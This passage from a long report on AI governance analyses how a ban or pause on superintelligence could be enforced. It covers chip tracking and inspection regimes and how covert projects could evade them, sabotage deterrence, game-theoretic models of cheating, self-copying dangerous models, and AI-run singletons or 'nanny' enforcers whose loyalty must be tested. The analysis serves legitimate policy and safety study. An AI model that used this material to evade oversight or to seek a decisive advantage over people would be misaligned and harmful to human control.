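| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Registering the smallest clusters would therefore take much longer than the treaty's 120 days. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 50 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months, possibly before anyone found it. Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous if it is built with 2025 methods, so the delay matters mainly if methods improve.

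Inspectors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition could cap yearly production so that no country stockpiled chips for a sudden breakout. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them.

At the declared facilities, inspectors would continuously monitor what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that could securely report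 their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think such chips are two to five years away.

Monitoring on this scale has precedents. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The treaty's limits on research would be harder to enforce. They cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train models across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited parts. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organizations that used to develop AI.

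Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, and the arithmetic supports them. If methods improved only threefold a year, then after four years a fifth of one H100 could do the work of 16 today (16 ÷ 3^4). According to the table, authorities would never register single chips, so without effective limits on research, the other controls would probably fail within a few years.

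A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours of the coalition's approval. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But approval would require consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would have to keep relying on satellites, spies and informants, and the treaty would offer the informants asylum.

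If a country inside or outside the treaty worked toward superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, they could carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centers. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack it if it later began dangerous work.

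The treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. This report calls that an enforced ending. They concede that it may not be practical to maintain the treaty for as long as necessary. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

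### Which failures governments could repair

Barnett, one of the treaty's co-authors, takes this scheme as the starting point of *The Closing Window* and considers fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to carry it out. He rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |
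| Difficult to reverse | Authorities cannot track existing chips or new production; training across scattered sites becomes practical; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on advancing AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can keep itself running |

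These are one researcher's judgments, but they follow a sensible pattern. Governments can change their minds about inspections and replace a faulty monitoring device, but they cannot make people forget a better method or be sure of recovering every copy of a file. The "reversible" failures can still do permanent damage. Barnett lists both refused inspections and defeated chip monitoring as possible causes of a dangerous model. Even if Iran readmitted inspectors, they would still have to find out what happened to the uranium while they were away.

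Barnett defines catastrophically dangerous models broadly. The definition includes models that could do catastrophic harm directly, models that could greatly speed up the development of such systems, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Once such a model exists, watching large training sites is no longer enough, because a copy can run on only a few chips and nobody can prove that all copies are gone. Enforcers would have to monitor everyday AI use. They might search it for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or improving AI, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor clusters of a few chips, which the treaty leaves alone because finding them is hard.

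Interviews with researchers would reveal much less once a model could do AI research by itself. If a dangerous model could also copy itself between computers, stopping it might require extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these might fail.

The draft treaty assumes this line has not been crossed. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Given OpenAI's concerns about Astra's cyberattack abilities, a treaty signed now might need some of the everyday monitoring its authors hoped to avoid.

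### When almost anyone could be a rival

Bostrom examined an extreme case of this problem in 2019. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued invention may eventually produce a technology that devastates civilization by default, unless the world becomes much better at preventing its misuse. In one of his examples, somebody discovers how to destroy a city with materials available everywhere.

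Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment. With eight billion people in the world, that would be more than 8,000 attackers. He suggests that halving their number might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few attackers might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Censorship would not be a lasting solution either, since others could make the same discovery.

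Bostrom concludes that states would need "preventive policing", the ability to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, not much more than the world now spends on AI chips and data centers. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

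Money may therefore not be the main obstacle. Bostrom also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try something better. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. His paper describes what a general ability to control such technologies would require, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

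AI is not yet a technology of this kind, because building a leading model takes resources that few people have. It would become one if a person could train a dangerous model, or run a stolen one, on a computer at home. The draft treaty limits research partly to prevent this.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of enforcement that could start without a treaty. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival's AI project that seemed likely to give the rival overwhelming power or to escape the rival's control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

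A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then secretly sabotage a training run or use malware to attack the data center's cooling or power supply. As a last step, it might bomb the site or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already vulnerable to such attacks, because data centers above ground cannot be defended against the fastest missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

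These threats would take continual work to maintain. Governments would have to explain what they would attack and how far they would go, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a wider war. They should also build data centers away from cities, refrain from fortifying them, and stop chips from reaching groups that threats might not deter. They would need inspections or very good spies to avoid attacking harmless services. Governments would therefore have to do much of the treaty's work of tracking chips and checking how they are used.

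Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as temporary, since hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving, and warns that it could lead to nuclear escalation. The threats work only if governments believe that others will carry them out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several other critiques, including one by David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, on how the proposal would have to change to deter rivals.

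Sabotage would be quicker to organize than a treaty but more dangerous to use, because it could mean attacking a nuclear power. It also works best against large, visible projects. A treaty might end in the same attacks, but governments would have more chances to learn what a rival was doing before ordering an attack.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Some critics think all such schemes are either impossible or intolerable. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry, and that the major powers would not trust one another enough or want their advanced technology inspected. *AI pause will likely backfire* doubts that a global pause would work, and argues that the institutions needed to enforce one would unacceptably increase the risk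 of permanent global tyranny. It cites a longer argument for the second point by Matthew Barnett, who is not the author of *The Closing Window*.

Matthew Barnett made the argument in 2023, about a ban with no fixed end. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that broke the ban could become extremely rich. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the reward for breaking ranks is much smaller.
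2. Training will become cheap. From an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he infers that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023.
3. A ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% might gain only about a decade, because the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years.
4. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

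He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He would accept one to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he does not think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough. He also warns that temporary bans can become permanent. Germany's 2011 suspension of nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

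His estimate of 10^24 FLOP equals the most training compute the draft treaty would ever allow without an exemption. If he is right, the treaty's limit would eventually be too high, and enforcers would have to watch much smaller projects.

The best reply is that enforcement would start out narrower. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Intelligence agencies can probably find any site with 10,000 H100s, since each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential to advancing the frontier. If enforcement began under these conditions, governments could concentrate on a few factories, the large data centers and several thousand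 specialists, and most people would hardly notice.

The number of people involved grows quickly if governments have to look beyond these specialists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a project using a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

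How intrusive a ban became would therefore depend mainly on whether the limits on research held. Matthew Barnett assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper and algorithms will keep improving as they have in the past, while the draft treaty tries to stop both trends. If the treaty succeeded, inspectors could keep watching much the same sites for decades, but if it only slowed the trends, they would have to move on to smaller clusters and eventually to personal computers. The small number of factories and experts answers the objection well for the first years of a ban, but not for an indefinite ban. Even a successful ban would restrict what some scientists could publish and teach.

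Scher and colleagues also reply that the present race threatens freedom more, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a strong argument for a ban if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but a weaker one if the alternative is less drastic regulation. It also does not show that enforcers would use their powers only against AI. The researchers suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. These would have to survive for as long as the ban did, through many changes of government.

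Peter Barnett argues that acting early would limit the burden. Governments could start now by tracking AI chips and requiring new ones to report their location. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These measures would not halt AI development, and he expects them to cost relatively little.

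He does not put a figure on it, but the trend is hard to dispute, because each year there are more chips to find and people can do more with the ones that enforcers miss. Governments would have to act before the danger was obvious, since nobody knows where the point of no return is.

### What a decisive act would change

If a decisive act destroyed both the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, enforcers could avoid much of the search for hardware. Scher and colleagues considered a peaceful version, in which governments dismantle the chips and factories themselves. They think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. Enforcers could watch for new factories instead of checking what millions of chips were doing. The researchers still preferred to leave the chips in place, because existing AI is useful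 and they think monitoring is feasible.

Destroying only the chips would help much less, because the factories would still be working and enforcers would have to monitor them almost immediately. The limits on research would be necessary in either case, since the knowledge would survive.

A decisive act might also lose the enforcers the help they would need from governments. Under the draft treaty, national authorities find most of the small clusters, using sales records, police investigations and rewards for owners who come forward. Governments that had just lost their hardware to a private group or a foreign power might refuse to help, as Iran refused to let inspectors return to its bombed sites. Critch's plan to persuade governments with demonstrations could instead create the political will that Scher and colleagues say is missing.

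The AI that carried out the act would also be a problem. A system able to destroy the world's chips would almost certainly meet Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its builders had trained it only for that task, because someone else might modify it. Deleting the model would not reassure anyone else. If the group kept the model for future enforcement, the group would have to protect the files from spies, hackers and its own staff for as long as anyone could find a cluster to run them on.

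## Whether restraint becomes harder to hold as time passes

Anyone who holds rivals back must do so while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. A government that broke a ban in the ban's third year would have much more computing power than one that broke it in the first, so others would have less time to react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyzes this problem for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development and might each restart in secret.

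One country is six months ahead of the other. They pause when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering, at the start of the 18-month scenario that Gan used in the earlier paper. Both continue safety research during the pause.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*. Copying the leader's ideas closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, so copying slows down as the follower gets closer.

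If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / *a*

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4. Gan shows that a follower that had been keeping pace catches up in (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead. With u at 4, that is about twice the lead, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months, compared with six for one that copied nothing. A leader can therefore pause for longer before its rival catches up if the rival depends heavily on copying.

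The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lead. Gan then worked backward to find how much the follower must be copying. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, copying initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

While both countries comply, neither builds a stronger model, and the visible gap between them stays the same. But factories keep delivering chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a country needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. The speed at which a country could do research therefore doubles every year.

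A follower that cheats after a year of compliance starts with the same model as before, but does its own research twice as fast. Copying is no faster, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6. If the follower cheats after two years, catching up takes 5.7 months.

A fixed standard for detecting violations therefore becomes inadequate. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors take ten months to find out, the follower will already have overtaken the leader, although detection within ten months would have been soon enough at the start. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time, planning an earlier restart, or using other safeguards.

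Gan's figures stop at two years. Extending the same equation gives a catch-up time of just over a month after five years and about a day after ten. The extrapolated figures should not be taken literally, because they imply a millionfold increase in computing power over the decade. Sales of AI chips have also been growing more slowly than Gan assumes, doubling about every nine months. But slower growth only delays the result, because the follower's catch-up time falls toward zero as long as its computing power keeps growing without limit.

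### What would deter cheating, and who would pay for it

Whether the agreement holds depends on what each country stands to gain. In Gan's example, the possible outcomes have these values for either country:

- It advances while the other waits: 3.2
- Both pause: 2.5
- Both race: 1.0
- It waits while the other advances: 0.6

The value of each outcome combines survival, control over AI, development costs and the chance of catastrophe. That chance is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other does, so they end up racing.

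With monitoring, a country that cheats risks discovery. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. Complying guarantees 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%.

Suppose that monitoring would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and that the other country has w months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This leads to two limits on m:

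- **Deterrence:** m must be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), a measure of how tempting it is to cheat.
- **Participation:** each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of m, m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. If the leader can restart immediately, w is the follower's catch-up time.

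| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring cost per country | Gain from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of the necessary monitoring would exceed each country's gain from the agreement. Even before then, the model shows only that cooperation is possible, because both countries still race if each expects the other to cheat.

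Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard. With a 32% chance of discovery, a secret project would still succeed 68% of the time. That risk of discovery may be enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but not one that is overconfident or cares more about control. To cut the chance of success to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which is over three times the most they would pay for.

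### How much the dates depend on the inputs

The example covers a planned pause of 36 months. Gan varies its assumptions, with these results:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
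| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold for as long as cheating could benefit anyone. After month 31.8, cheating would no longer help because the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

Shared safety research helps by making cooperation safer. In the example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cheating less tempting and makes countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so they can manage with 5.4 months of warning instead of 6.9.

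These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence and the monitoring cost as an illustration. Other choices give very different results. In the full model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a three-year pause. With those figures, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4.

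The follower in the example is also unusually weak, with its own research going no faster than 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. China probably has considerably more computing power than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies that China had about two million altogether, or a tenth of the world's stock. Gan also varies the example so that the follower copies less and does more research itself. The agreement then lasts until month 8 if the follower's research is as fast as about 7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and until month 2.5 if the figure is about 18%. If the rest of the example were right, an agreement between the United States and China might last only a few months.

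Gan points out that being overtaken need not be a strategic defeat, although the model treats it as one. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full three years. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but then has nobody ahead to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6.

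In this example, cheating would not be decisive if only arriving first mattered. The shrinking warning time matters if a country can use a temporary lead before its rival recovers. A decisive act would use the lead this way, so the more feasible decisive acts are, the more seriously governments would have to take a brief lead.

### When one side imposes the ban

Gan does not consider a decisive act, so the following is an inference from the model, not one of its results. A group that had carried out such an act would not need anyone's consent, so the participation limit would disappear and the group could spend as much on monitoring as it could afford.

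The deterrence limit would remain and would probably become stricter. In Gan's example, a country that complies can expect half of the control over AI. If an imposed ban left it with none, complying would be worth only 0.7 by the same formula, while a successful breakout could still be worth 3.2. Even if a cheater lost everything when caught, deterring it would require a 78% chance of discovery instead of 32%, which takes about four times as much monitoring. A victor can do more monitoring, but it may also need more because its rivals have less reason to cooperate.

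The warning time would also keep shrinking unless rivals' computing power stopped growing. Destroying chips once would not stop that growth, because the factories would replace them. Better methods would shorten the warning time too, so an enforcer would need to limit both chips and research, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Unless an enforcer keeps developing stronger AI, it has to keep the supply of chips a rival can use from growing. A large total supply is less dangerous if inspectors control nearly all of it.

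### A five-year pause in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a detailed plan published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, relies on that kind of control. It recommends, but does not predict, that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They let AI advance under supervision until 2035, pause at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

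In this scenario, AI developers publish all their research, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side also deliberately leaves its computing power vulnerable to destruction by the other, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains its chip tracking, which resembles the draft treaty's. The governments would jointly supervise the chipmakers and move existing chips to licensed sites that both countries could inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5% of these chips and calculate that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

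Five years is a long pause compared with the one in Gan's example. If the calculation is extended that far with the same payoffs, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumed, and the leader would have to respond to a violation almost immediately. The comparison is rough because Plan A pauses AI at a much more advanced level than Gan's example does.

Chip tracking is a good answer to part of this problem. Gan assumes that a cheater can use its country's whole growing stock of chips, but under Plan A a covert project would get no new ones. It would fall further behind the open projects in computing power each year, and its hardware would gradually wear out. In the scenario's main branch, such a project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

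Monitoring might also be much cheaper than in Gan's example, where it uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating on the first day. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at less than $10 billion for the initial verification hardware, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center. At those prices, the expense of monitoring would probably not end the agreement. Gan leaves out the risk that inspections could show a rival what to attack, a worry that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

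The 98.5% may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled, about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and twice the share the planners expect to miss. Indictments and investigative reporting account for less than half of that total. But the smugglers had to evade only American controls, and joint supervision of the factories should make new diversions harder.

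By 2029, even 1.5% of 200 million H100 equivalents would give a covert project three million, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Whether that is enough depends on how far the open projects have advanced and how many of their methods the covert project can copy.

Tracking also does less to stop a government from breaking the agreement openly. The planners want AI to advance mainly through more computing power, which inspectors can count, and not through better methods, which a covert project could copy. The licensed sites therefore keep growing. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on unsolved problems, relays Tom Davidson's objection that this adds "dry tinder", because companies or governments could quickly use all that computing power to build stronger AI if the rules broke down. This is the danger in Gan's model, in which the capacity to break out grows while the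 visible gap stays the same.

Plan A would also make the two countries more evenly matched. With all research public, neither would have much of a lead to lose, and a cheater would be ahead as soon as it made progress. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals never holds if a six-month lead is decisive. If a lead has to reach 12 months to be decisive, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, and if it has to reach 18 months, until month 22.8. These results assume that the other country responds to cheating only by rejoining the race. Threatening to destroy a cheater's data centers might deter cheating better, but then the agreement would depend on governments' willingness to attack a nuclear power.

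### Objections to the bargain and to the pace

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the American and Chinese governments would ever agree to Plan A. The plan attracts China with algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that Washington would probably reject those concessions, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

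Gan's participation limit points to a similar difficulty. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI if they race. If the leader instead expected 55%, the agreement could hold only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9, because the follower would have less to gain from cooperating. Even with good inspections, the countries would still have to agree on how to divide power.

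A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought that governments willing to adopt Plan A might as well dismantle the chip industry and disperse its engineers. They estimated that it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, so a collapse of the agreement would be far less urgent. They also doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than about half, and trusted governments more to control physical things like factories.

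The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project would matter more. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage if others have millions running in inspected data centers. But if everyone else had given up their chips, the same stock might be the most powerful in the world, and its owners would have years to improve their methods. The commenter thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that even a very capable AI would have few robots or data centers to use.

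A decisive act that burned the world's GPUs would stop the growth that shortens the warning time, but it would also make any chips the enforcers missed more valuable.

Another commenter objected that publishing all research could help someone find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of new ideas instead. The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A does try to slow the development of new methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

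The planners do not expect such an agreement to last indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main US-Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. It adds that "trustless deals become impossible" once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI.

The post therefore recommends that the countries get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. Plan A is a postponement by the definitions used here, because rivals would eventually become too small to find even if inspections continued.

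## Whether an AI could keep rivals out for good

Better methods would eventually let rivals build dangerous AI with too little hardware for human inspectors to notice. A decisive act might solve this by leaving behind an AI, or an institution run with AI, that could monitor everyone for as long as necessary using few resources. This would still count as an enforced ending, since the danger would return if the monitor failed, but while it worked, safe AI would not have to compete with unsafe AI.

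### A world with one authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge.

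Bostrom thinks a group with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to keep others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its security. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that an AI would have fewer reasons to hesitate than the United States had during its nuclear monopoly. He writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He also imagines a superintelligent singleton that people hardly notice, which guarantees security and leaves almost everything else to them.

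Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketches a specific enforcer. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has in mind a system perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it these goals, among others:

- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
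- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- avoid changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. The 200 years is an arbitrary figure for how long people might need to learn to build a much more powerful AI safely. If they had not learned by then, they could start the Nanny again. If they learned after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thinks would be pleasant enough. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a version that would prevent vastly superhuman AI forever.

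According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while making itself vastly more intelligent. But his list of goals partly supports the objection, because ending scarcity without doing anything most people would oppose requires a broad understanding of what people want. An AI that only stopped dangerous AI projects would need much less of that understanding.

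### How an institution could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask how long an institution staffed by AI could survive. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible but leave open whether it is likely.

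Past governments have lost wars, changed course when their leaders died, or fallen to coups. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies, and its AI staff would not age. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, nobody inside the government would be in a position to overthrow it. (Aging may matter less than one would think: Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without it.)

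The institution would have to preserve its goals, keep its AI systems loyal to them, and defeat anyone who tried to interfere.

Preserving the goals is the easiest part, because digital files can be copied exactly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an error corrupts any one copy before the next check. With three independent copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. The institution could spread its copies around the world so that no local disaster destroyed them all. It could also store whole AI minds that know the founders' intentions in detail and can judge cases the founders never thought of.

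Loyalty is harder to guarantee, because an AI that learns about the world may change its goals as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

1. Reset each system often to a state that others have thoroughly tested.
2. For important decisions, start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their answers.
3. Have systems that know less about a task supervise those that know more, so that an argument that corrupts one does not reach the other.
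4. Test copies in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

If some line of thought kept corrupting the systems, the institution could forbid it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy or all technological change. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about the systems' loyalty than about the rest of their argument, because they cannot show they have thought of every way goals might drift.

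The institution could defeat interference by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The price would have to fall 600-fold to match the $140 per person that Bostrom estimated for his wearable tags. At the historical rates that Finnveden and colleagues cite, between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, that would take 11 to 36 years.

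They expect AI to speed up this fall in cost. But they doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving to settle space without permission. An enforcer of an AI ban would also have to look for forbidden research, which is easier to hide than an army. The cheap computing that made surveillance affordable would also help covert projects, unless the enforcer controlled nearly all of it.

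### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

This institution dominates the world from the start, so a single group would first have to gain that position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested how this might happen in a 2025 essay about export controls, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. If China could not get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but saw a possibility that, because AI can help to build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes how a leader could put up barriers that make catching up practically impossible.

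Kokotajlo had made a more detailed argument in 2019. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. He considered leads of that length reasonably common, and thought a developer that used everyone else's discoveries and kept its own discoveries secret might hold one for several years.

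He later realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose a developer has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year. The developer is three years ahead. If AI then makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year, and a 300-idea lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the developer would need 3,000 secret ideas.

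Kokotajlo compares competing AI developers to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public discoveries help all developers, the gap in seconds shrinks. He concludes that a lead tends to shrink automatically unless the leader produces a large share of all progress. He thinks a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably still have a large enough share. Christiano doubts that a company could pull so far ahead but agrees that a major nation could.

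A commenter asked whether power might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, his original argument is stronger than he feared, because a few months could bring as much progress as decades once did.

The correction also applies only while everyone is still racing. A leader needs to stay ahead only until it carries out the decisive act. Afterwards, rivals have few chips and no new models to copy, so the leader could widen its lead even if that lead had been shrinking before. But widening it requires building stronger AI, which the decisive act was supposed to make unnecessary.

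### Should the enforcer stay the same or improve?

The main objection to a permanent AI enforcer can be set out in steps:

1. After the act, some people will still know how to work on AI, and a few may do so in secret.
2. Their methods can improve, so the most capable AI that a covert project could build gets more capable over time.
3. The enforcer has to stop every such project before it produces an AI that the enforcer cannot handle.
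4. If the enforcer's abilities stay fixed, a covert project may eventually overtake it.
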